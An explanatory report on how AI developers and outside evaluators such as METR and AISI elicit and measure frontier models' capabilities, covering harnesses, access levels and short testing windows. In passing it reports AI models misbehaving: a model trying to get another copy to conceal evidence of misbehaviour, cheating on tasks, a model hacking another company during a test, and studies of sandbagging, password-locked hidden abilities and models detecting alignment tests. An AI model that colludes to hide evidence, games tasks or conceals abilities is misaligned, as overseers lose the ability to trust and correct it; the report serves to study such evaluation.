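Engineering work on the harness can raise a model's score by tens of percentage points or have no effect. The gains are largest when the harness fits the model or task poorly, and evaluators often can't tell that the fit is poor until they have read many failed runs. In September 2024, a few days of work raised OpenAI's o1-preview from below the leading public models to level with the best of them.

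### What elicitation engineers do

METR sometimes uses "elicitation" only for work on the harness, as in its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) also counts picking the best of several answers and having copies of a model criticise one another.

Few evaluators have published how much effort this work takes. For METR's (2024) study of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, staff spent a day or two improving the prompts for the raw version of GPT-4 and used 8,947 human ratings to train a model that chose between possible actions. At one minute per rating, the ratings would take one person almost four working weeks. The other effort figures in this table are rough estimates.

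| Technique | What the engineer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrites instructions and adds worked examples | Hours to a few days, and little specialist skill |
| Tools | Adds a command line, a file editor or a browser, and makes them reliable | Days of software engineering |
| Memory compaction | Has the harness shorten the record of earlier work | Days of software engineering, and long runs to test it |
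| Choosing among attempts | Has the model propose several actions or answers and picks one | Extra compute, and human ratings if a trained model does the picking |
| Repairing spurious failures | Reads transcripts, finds faults and reruns tasks | Hours of reading in each round |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples | Training data, machine-learning skill and the developer's permission |

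In METR's study, the agent proposed eight actions at every step and carried out the one with the highest rating. This roughly doubled the tokens used per step, because the rating model had to read everything too.

Repairing failures takes the most judgement. METR (2024) published guidelines for it, but called them reasoned guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation that way. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as when the harness cuts off the end of the instructions or the model waits for approval when nobody is there to give it. METR recommends fixing these even in the final scored runs, by rerunning the task or counting the attempt as a success. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Engineers should try to fix real failures on practice tasks, but any that remain in the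 final runs count against the model.

Some fixes help on one task but hurt on another. A model prompted to check every step may make fewer mistakes on short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones.

METR's guidelines allow engineers to stop once they have dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. If each cause took half a day to diagnose, fix and test, five would take up two and a half of the three working days that AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

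### o1-preview in September 2024

o1-preview was one of the first models that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, and METR's harness was not designed for that. OpenAI (2024) summarised METR's test in its system card. METR had o1-preview itself for only six days, but it had received an early version on August 26, which gave it up to two weeks to learn how this kind of model behaved.

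With a simple harness, o1-preview did worse than public models on METR's tasks. It had trouble using tools and responding sensibly to their output. But METR noticed that it was better than public models at planning, giving advice and writing a piece of code in one go. METR then built a harness around those strengths, in which o1-preview advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The resulting agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did with METR's baseline harness.

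The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so METR had not built a harness that was better for every model. The higher score also came from several models working together, with o1-preview advising the others. It is still relevant to risk because a user could combine models in the same way.

Without the extra work, METR would have reported that OpenAI's new model was weaker at these tasks than models anyone could already use. Even the improved score was probably too low. METR found that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. It expected that more inference compute or a little fine-tuning would raise the score further, and it could not confidently set an upper bound in the time it had.

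Apollo Research tested the same models for scheming and, according to the system card, used basic agents with "modest capability elicitation effort". METR's basic harness had understated what o1-preview could do, so Apollo's agents may have understated the models' abilities too.

METR originally developed Triframe, one of its two main harnesses, for o1-preview (METR, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026), and still used it to measure GPT-5 a year later. Before every action in Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated action.

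### Earlier studies of training and hidden abilities

The 2024 study of GPT-4 suggests that a developer's own training matters more than the harness. METR used 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering a research question, with 500,000 tokens for each. In the simplest harness, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded about 5 percent of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded about 30 percent of the time. METR gained about as much by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best harness.

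METR's improvements to the prompts, tools and choice of actions raised the score only from 30 to 38 percent, which was not statistically significant. It is easier to lower a model's score, since two open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness with the same model.

METR warned that its results were not conclusive. The raw model got only a day or two of prompting, so the results may overstate the gain from OpenAI's training. They may also understate the gain from METR's own work, because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service. Developers had probably trained their models less for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, which could leave outsiders more room to improve performance on dangerous tasks.

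In 2023, Davidson and colleagues were more optimistic about cheap improvements. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, some enhancements made after training improved a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1 percent of the cost of training. But 1 percent of a $500 million training run is $5 million, which a developer can easily afford and a nonprofit evaluator probably can't.

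Neither study could show how much ability was still hidden, because nobody knew everything those models could do. *The Elicitation Game*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, avoids this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. The researchers trained language models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring them out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few worked examples did fairly well, as did prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it. Activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model as it runs, was not effective.

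The ranking of methods may not apply to every case, because a model that has learned to respond to a password may behave differently from one that uses its tools poorly. But the ranking suggests that an evaluator who can only change the prompt may miss abilities that fine-tuning would reveal.

### Harness effects on current models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much the harness matters, mostly because they compare different harnesses. The largest effects come from using a general harness for a specialised task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with SWE-Agent, a harness made for repairing software, and 34 percent with a general one. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent with the same change. An experienced engineer could avoid this mistake in an afternoon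 by choosing a harness made for the task, but often none exists for a new test of dangerous capabilities.

Differences between good coding harnesses are much smaller. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest of these gaps was statistically distinguishable from zero. But token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, which would matter under a fixed token budget. If one harness solved a task with 200,000 tokens, another that needed 40 times as many would use 8 million, more than three times the 2.5 million limit that AISI uses for its trend estimates.

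For AI research, which is closer to what METR tests for, the harness made little difference. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 research and development tasks. Each model worked in Claude Code, its own developer's harness (for Opus, also Claude Code) and OpenCode, an open-source harness. The overall results were similar across harnesses, and the models ranked in the same order. The harness mainly affected how consistent the models were from one attempt to the next.

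More elaborate harnesses are not reliably better. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's published scores on software repair range from 23.2 percent with SWE-agent to 38.8 percent with Agentless, which follows a deliberately narrow procedure. It concludes that well-designed tools matter more than the number of features. This is encouraging for evaluators with little time, since a simple harness is quicker to build and repair.

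### When METR's own harness did better

METR's results suggest that outside evaluators can't rely on a developer's own coding product to bring out the most in its models, although using it could save several days. In a preliminary and imperfect comparison of harnesses for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50 percent time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with its own main harness. A simple harness with compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's main one. METR suspected that Codex was designed for somewhat different work, and METR had spent much less time refining the compaction harness than its main one.

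In February 2026, METR made a more careful comparison using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found no statistically significant difference between its own harnesses and the developers' products. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, in 50.7 percent of the resamples, while GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe in only 14.5 percent.

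The transcripts help explain why products with so much engineering behind them did no better. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. People usually use these products interactively and can correct such mistakes, but METR's tasks run without human involvement.

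METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so it rescored those runs. Suspecting that Claude Code needed more tokens, it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. METR still described its versions of both products as rough, and thought that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could improve the results moderately. So even a comparison that finds no difference takes a fair amount of engineering.

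### Do newer models need less elicitation?

On coding tasks, engineering effort probably makes less difference for stronger models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares results on SWE-bench Verified and reports that replacing a minimal harness with an advanced one helps weak models more than strong ones. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another benchmark with the same pattern. This is probably because developers now train models to use tools, recover from errors and plan long tasks, which harness engineers once had to handle outside the model.

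Part of the pattern may arise because scores can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose a better harness prevents half of a model's failures. A weak model that scores 40 percent would rise to 70, while a strong one that scores 90 would rise only to 95. The harness is equally useful to both, but the strong model's gain looks small because the test has become too easy for it.

A small model's score can depend heavily on the harness. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 on command-line tasks in a harness designed for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands. The much larger GLM-5.2 got its best result in terminus-2, a harness that makes the model send keystrokes to a live terminal, while Tmax-9B, another small model, got its worst result there.

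But some of the strongest models are sensitive too. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages, ran eight models in four harnesses. GLM-5.1 scored between 78 and 79 percent in all of them, while the most sensitive model's best and worst scores were 22.5 percentage points apart. Claude Code was the best harness, or tied for best, for two versions of Claude Opus, but GPT-5.5 did better in Hermes than in OpenAI's own Codex and the other harnesses. An evaluator could not have predicted these differences from the models' strength or who made them.

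The evidence also comes almost entirely from ordinary software and office work, which developers train for heavily. A model that can fix a bug without help might still need a lot of help to operate biological software, which fewer people have built harnesses for. o1-preview needed special treatment because it was a new kind of model, not because it was weak. The next model that works in an unfamiliar way could need it too, and evaluators would have to discover this during the access window.

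### How tuning can distort comparisons

If an evaluator spends a week fitting a harness to model A and then runs an equally capable model B in it unchanged, A will probably score higher, and readers may take it for the better model. Uneven effort can also distort trends over time. New models may look too weak if evaluators keep using last year's harness, and progress may look too fast if they put more tuning into each release than the last.

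Such errors can easily change a ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a comparison on SWE-bench Pro in which the top six models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other when they all used the same standard harness. On the related SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher with its developer's harness than with SWE-agent. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations of frontier models and harnesses in which the models' ranking reversed between harnesses.

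Using the same harness for every model doesn't fully solve this, because it may suit some models better than others. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR reports each model's time horizon from its better harness, which is sensible for estimating what each model can do but makes the comparison less direct.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, makes a similar distinction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends that evaluators always score models by the same rules, but lets them vary the prompts and settings when they want to know the most a model can do. It mainly covers question-answering tests, though many of its recommendations also apply to agents.

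It also recommends dividing the test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for early exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the rest for the final score. It describes tuning and scoring on the same questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. With a true success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points if 100 questions are scored and 10 points if only 25 are. Evaluators with thousands of questions can set aside a smaller share for tuning. Those with a few dozen expensive agent tasks can't do this as easily, so they have to build more tasks or accept a less certain result.

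AISI staff spent two months standardising how they run elicitation experiments so that each team wouldn't have to relearn these lessons. Their protocol is to set a baseline, run a small pilot and fix egregious failures, and to try every prompting technique that might improve the model's performance. They also record what didn't work, so that colleagues don't waste part of the next access window on it.

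AISI also uses elicitation experiments to estimate what different attackers could do with the same model. A novice may know only how to rewrite a prompt, so results from a harness with several cooperating agents would overstate the danger from that person. A well-funded group could build such a harness and keep improving it for months after the model's release. An evaluator with a week of access has to guess how much that extra work would raise the score.

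## What do developers' own teams have that outside testers lack?

A developer's own team can test a model for months during its training, retrain it, examine its internals and put questions to the people who built it. Outside evaluators usually get API access to one or two nearly finished checkpoints. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have given a few of them more, especially visible reasoning and written information, but outsiders still rarely get to retrain a model or examine its internals.

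### Months with the model

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 throughout its training, according to the model's system card. Staff tested several snapshots with the usual safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. They also had a language model check 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging and refusals. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version. In July 2026, Anthropic likewise tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 alongside the fully trained one. Apollo Research, by comparison, received its two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 in the two weeks before launch.

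Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a set of virology questions correctly at one checkpoint and 20 percent at the next, after safety training. A developer's team with both results will suspect that the model can still answer the questions but has been trained not to. An outside evaluator with only the later checkpoint may conclude that the model can't answer them, unless its refusals are obvious.

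Developers' staff also learn a model's quirks by using it in their daily work. They find out which prompts and tools suit it. If it keeps misusing a tool, they can ask the engineers who trained it how to use that tool properly. METR had to discover for itself, in about two weeks, that o1-preview was better at giving advice than at carrying it out.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much an evaluator can learn in a week also depends on what the developer lets them do with the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

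| Depth | What the evaluator can do | Main danger for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send text and read the replies, sometimes with the model's reasoning, several checkpoints or a helpful-only version | Someone misuses a version without safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token | Someone works out the model's size and architecture |
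| White-box | Also see and change all the model's internal states, and fine-tune it towards any goal they define | Someone reconstructs parts of the model |

Deeper access can save time. Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how often a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the true rate is 20 percent. With black-box access, the evaluator needs 64 queries to get a standard error of 5 percentage points. With grey-box access, the evaluator can see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token. A single query could then give a value of about −1.6 for the correct answer, which converts to 20 percent. This works less well when the model reasons at length before answering, because its reasoning, and therefore its answer, can vary between runs.

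Fine-tuning matters more for dangerous capabilities, since *The Elicitation Game* found it was the best way to recover hidden abilities. OpenAI did this work in-house for gpt-oss and asked outsiders to review it. OpenAI says the review took several weeks. It changed its fine-tuning process in response to some recommendations and explained why it rejected others. The reviewers improved the experiment but depended on OpenAI to run it.

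White-box access lets researchers look inside a model for signs of lying, for example, or alter its internal states to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. Charnock and colleagues expect this access to give the most accurate results. But activation steering, one way of altering internal states, was ineffective in *The Elicitation Game*.

Brundage and colleagues found that grey-box and white-box access were still very limited in December 2025, and that most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users get.

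Testers who have only ordinary users' access may not be able to test a model properly. Several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 after its release, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Some requests fell back to a less capable model under the same name, and even professional testers could not easily tell which model they were using. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent.

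### What visible reasoning adds

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a helpful-only version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. Most evaluators get far less. METR's access to the model still counts as black-box in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, because it did not let METR retrain the model or inspect its internals.

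Reading a model's reasoning can change how testers interpret a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model answered correctly anyway, so it did not seem to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52 percent of these runs, and none of the comparison runs, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. A tester who saw only the answers would have found the result more reassuring.

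### What only insiders know

A developer's own staff know things that outside testers can't learn by running the model, such as how long the company has had one that capable. METR needed that information when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do six months later. It assumed that OpenAI had already had a similarly capable model for 60 days, which gave a worst-case time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, and it settled on 20 hours as a conservative limit. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a further 60 days would raise the forecast by about 40 percent. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that made METR more confident in the limit, but readers can't check it.

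Developers also see what a model does when thousands of employees use it. OpenAI told METR about incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR might never have seen this behaviour in a short series of tests.

Anthropic also gave METR answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of its internal review when METR reviewed part of the company's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

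Compute is harder to compare. Developers own or rent the machines and can use them to train models as well as run them, while evaluators depend on what developers allow. That allowance can be generous, at least for public models. In March 2026, someone stole one of METR's API keys and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of tokens, which the developer had given METR for free. METR (2026) explains that it was slow to notice partly because its own experiments use so many tokens and the key had no spending limit. METR was also used to rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, when it tested unreleased models.

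### What a written assurance can and can't replace

METR has tried to fill some of these gaps by asking developers to answer questions in writing. It first did this with OpenAI for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits the answers with increasing its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of what OpenAI had told it. Among other things, OpenAI stated that:

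- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically;
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

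If what a developer tells outside testers about its model is true, it can save them a great deal of work. METR could have spent months trying harnesses without knowing whether OpenAI had a better one, and testers can't learn exactly what a developer rewarded during training by querying the finished model.

But even a truthful answer covers only what the company knows. If OpenAI's engineers had not found the best way to run the model, the assurance about elicitation would be correct, but METR's score would still be too low. The word "drastically" also weakens the assurance, because a technique that raised the success rate from 40 to 50 percent might not count as drastic. Several such techniques together could still matter a lot.

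METR could partly check the assurance about hidden reasoning. It used a GPT-5-based monitor to look for sandbagging in 51 of the transcripts with visible reasoning. The monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples in an earlier test. It flagged seven runs, and staff judged all seven to be false alarms. The result fits what OpenAI said, but it would look the same if training had taught the model to keep thoughts of sandbagging out of its reasoning. The transcripts are therefore weak evidence that the assurance is true, because METR needed it to rule out that kind of training.

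A written statement at least commits the company to claims that a leak or an investigation could later disprove. It would commit OpenAI more firmly if the public could read the exact words. METR staff member Lucas Sato said the redactions in the GPT-5 report included details and specific language from the checklist, and did not affect METR's conclusions.

The harness guide for GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful in that an evaluator can follow it and see whether the score rises. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving evaluators specific advice on getting the most out of its models. It also asked those measuring capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which outsiders might otherwise have left out. But in METR's preliminary test, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much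 lower time horizon in Codex than in METR's own harness, so an evaluator needs enough time to try both.

### Access that doesn't depend on a launch

Another way to narrow the gap is to assess a company's models on a schedule instead of just before a release. METR piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them.

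The assessment window ran for 21 weekdays, from February 16 to March 16, 2026. That is about twice as long as the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, but METR had to divide its attention among four companies. The exercise covered models the companies were already using internally, so no release date cut it short, and METR could look at models the public might not get for months, if ever. METR lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

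METR has also sent people to test companies' internal systems. According to METR's *Updates* page, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents. In October 2026, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. These exercises tested the companies' defences, not a new model's abilities, but they suggest that an outsider with deep access can find a lot in three weeks.

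### Why outsiders still find things

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own teams built the systems and had far longer to examine them, but they missed those vulnerabilities. Outside testers bring different methods and have less reason to assume the systems are sound, because their colleagues didn't build them.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's written risk assessments support the same conclusion. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it also noted some minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be others. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

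Internal teams have more resources, but they still face pressure to launch. In April 2025, people told the Financial Times that both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups had "just days" for testing. An employee who asks for another two weeks is asking their own employer to delay a product. Outside evaluators don't work for the developer, but they rely on it to invite them back.

### Security and staff time

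Companies have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

An honest evaluator can have a security failure too. In May 2026, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models repeatedly probed METR's systems. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished data, including some from sensitive models that should not have been in that database. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the hackers never exploited it. While it investigated the attack, METR shut off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data. An interruption like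 that could use up much of a ten-day access window.

Mistakes in running a test can also hurt other people. Willison (2026) reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test, and quotes Meta as blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular for the model's internet access. Meta compared the case to earlier ones involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

Security precautions take up staff time on both sides. METR has hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer. Developers need people to set up restricted accounts, keep records of who did what and answer evaluators' questions, and the employees who can do this may be busy with the launch. Charnock and colleagues think standard terms and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden, and that safeguards from other industries can probably handle most of the security risk. Brundage and colleagues note that companies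 already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms.

Secrecy can also make testing less efficient. In *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), METR explains that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it writes. A colleague outside the project who would recognise a strange failure at once can't look at the transcript, and in a two-week window, adding that person to the project may take too long to be worth it.

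### Who controls what evaluators publish

OpenAI has a broad right to approve what evaluators publish. Under the contract excerpts it has published, an unreleased model's outputs are confidential, as is any work the evaluator produces by using the model. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, which helps explain why so little is known about evaluators' access to most models.

METR did not change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI reviewed its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Once a model is public, METR can freely publish the parts of its work that depended only on information that is now public.

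When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk, Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This let METR see what would be withheld from the public and judge whether it mattered.

The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the public version, though they received a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response. They could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and until a company had approved some of that information for publication, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it needs good relationships with the companies and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither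 solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't easily tell from the report which was doing worst.

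## What have evaluators concluded from tests that ran short?

Evaluators have repeatedly warned that they may have underestimated a model because they lacked time, compute or engineering effort. Most then report their results as a lower bound, and some add a margin for abilities they may have missed. METR has also combined short tests with past trends and the developer's assurances to judge how dangerous a model is likely to be, which means relying on information it can't fully check. Apollo Research once declined to give any assessment.

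### The evaluators' own warnings

METR's warnings about o1-preview and o1 come from OpenAI's summaries of its work in two documents, both titled *o1 System Card*, from September and December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI reported together on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on o1 in December 2024. miclchen quotes METR's April 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's report on o3 from the same month.

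| Date | Model | Evaluator | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" | OpenAI |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US and UK institutes | "real-world users will likely discover additional techniques" | US AISI and UK AISI |
| December 2024 | o1 | METR | "does not consider this result a good upper bound" | OpenAI |
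| December 2024 | o1 | US and UK institutes | "may understate the level of capability that the models could achieve" | US AISI and UK AISI |
| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | "Most of the work reported here was conducted in a single week" | miclchen |
| April 2025 | o3 | METR | "We expect higher performance [on benchmarks] is possible with more elicitation effort" | TechCrunch |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | "we expect performance improvements would continue beyond that" | AISI |
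| May 2026 | All models | METR | "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite" | METR |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" | METR |

METR's warning about o1 is more useful than most because it estimates how many of the model's failures were spurious. METR tested an earlier checkpoint, which did about as well as people given two hours per task once METR had adapted the harness. It estimated that around 70 percent of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. According to OpenAI, METR didn't know which tool formats o1 had seen in training, so it couldn't just supply the right ones.

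Suppose a model succeeds in 40 percent of its runs and 70 percent of its failures are spurious. Turning every spurious failure into a success would raise its score to 82 percent. The real gain would be smaller, since a model that gets past one tool error may still fail later.

The two government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, ran into similar trouble with o1. The early version they tested had problems calling tools and formatting its output, so staff changed the prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors and reran the full set of tests. The institutes also cautioned that they had spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so a user with a larger budget could give the model more attempts or a better harness. In US AISI's hacking tests, each model had ten attempts of up to 100 messages at each of 40 exercises.

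The institutes had used nearly the same wording for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month earlier. OpenAI also reused a sentence from its o1 card in its o3 card, saying that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more capabilities than its tests had. Readers learn from a standard warning that tests in general miss things, but not whether a particular test missed more than others.

METR gave readers more detail when it tested DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public. It spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier ones, and wrote that a different harness might work much better. No developer had set a deadline for access, so METR was probably short of staff time, which a longer access window would not fix. METR also cites limited capacity on its page of time horizons, which in May 2026 had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

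In 2026, evaluators have more often described shortages of compute and of hard tasks. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens on the simulated network, and expected more tokens to help. But time pressure is still a problem at Anthropic, which acknowledged in February that its staff had hurriedly used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested that same model. A misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that teams under pressure may accept code they don't fully understand.

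### Reporting a lower bound

After Mythos Preview completed the whole simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI did not claim that the model could beat a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result still led AISI to urge organisations to improve their basic security.

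OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that its own dangerous-capability tests gave only a lower bound on risk. In the same document, it rated o1's risk as low for hacking and autonomy, which a lower bound alone can't establish.

OpenAI responded by releasing models step by step and monitoring how people use them. Monitoring can reveal abilities that testers missed, and OpenAI can restrict a model it hosts. But someone may misuse an ability before OpenAI notices it, and no company can recall a model that users have downloaded.

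### Adding a margin

An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability can assume that the model is somewhat more capable than its test results suggest. For many of its tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the score of whichever snapshot did best, even if the released version did worse. METR re-scored GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by counting cheating as success and leaving out seven faulty tasks, which raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered even the higher estimate far from concerning, so an error of this size would not have changed its conclusion.

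The difficulty is choosing the size of the margin, because the corrections that testers have published vary so much.

| What changed | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: cheating counted as success, faulty tasks removed | 2.7 hours | 5.25 hours | 1.9 |
| o1-preview: final version instead of a near-final one, on professional hacking exercises | 2.5% | 7.3% | 2.9 |
| AISI's hacking horizon for the most capable models: 20 times the tokens | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 |
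| GPT-5.6 Sol: cheating attempts discarded instead of failed | 11.3 hours | 71 hours | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: cheating attempts counted as success | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours | At least 24 |

The o1-preview figures come from OpenAI's own tests, in which each model had twelve attempts per exercise. A margin of two would have covered the corrections to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but none of the others.

Margins also become harder to use as models approach a dangerous level. Suppose a company worries about a time horizon of 100 hours and allows for a tenfold measurement error. A model measured at 3 hours would pass easily, but one measured at 11 hours would fail even though its true time horizon may be well below 100 hours.

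Anthropic had a similar problem with Opus 4.6. The company could rule out that a model had reached its next threshold for AI research if the model's test scores were low enough, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cutoffs. On one of these tests, the model did more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with the standard one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff judgement. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future harnesses, but some thought it could with a powerful enough harness. The company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out its thresholds with confidence.

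### Adding trends and assurances

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR drew a conclusion about danger from a two-week test by asking whether OpenAI was likely to develop either of two kinds of AI within six months if progress continued as before. The first would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. The second could acquire and keep the resources it needs to run independently of people.

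METR first checked that the model fitted the past trend. Its time horizon fell between the predictions of two trend lines, one doubling every seven months and the other every four. METR then resampled its data many times. From each resample, it estimated the model's horizon and how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, then projected the horizon forward at that rate, adding 60 days in case OpenAI already had a similar model. Only 2.5 percent of the projections for April 2026 exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR treated as the worst case for that date. METR believed that most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its limit.

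Even at that level, METR thought both dangers unlikely:

- A model would still fail more often than not on tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it.
- A tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation. METR expected that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.
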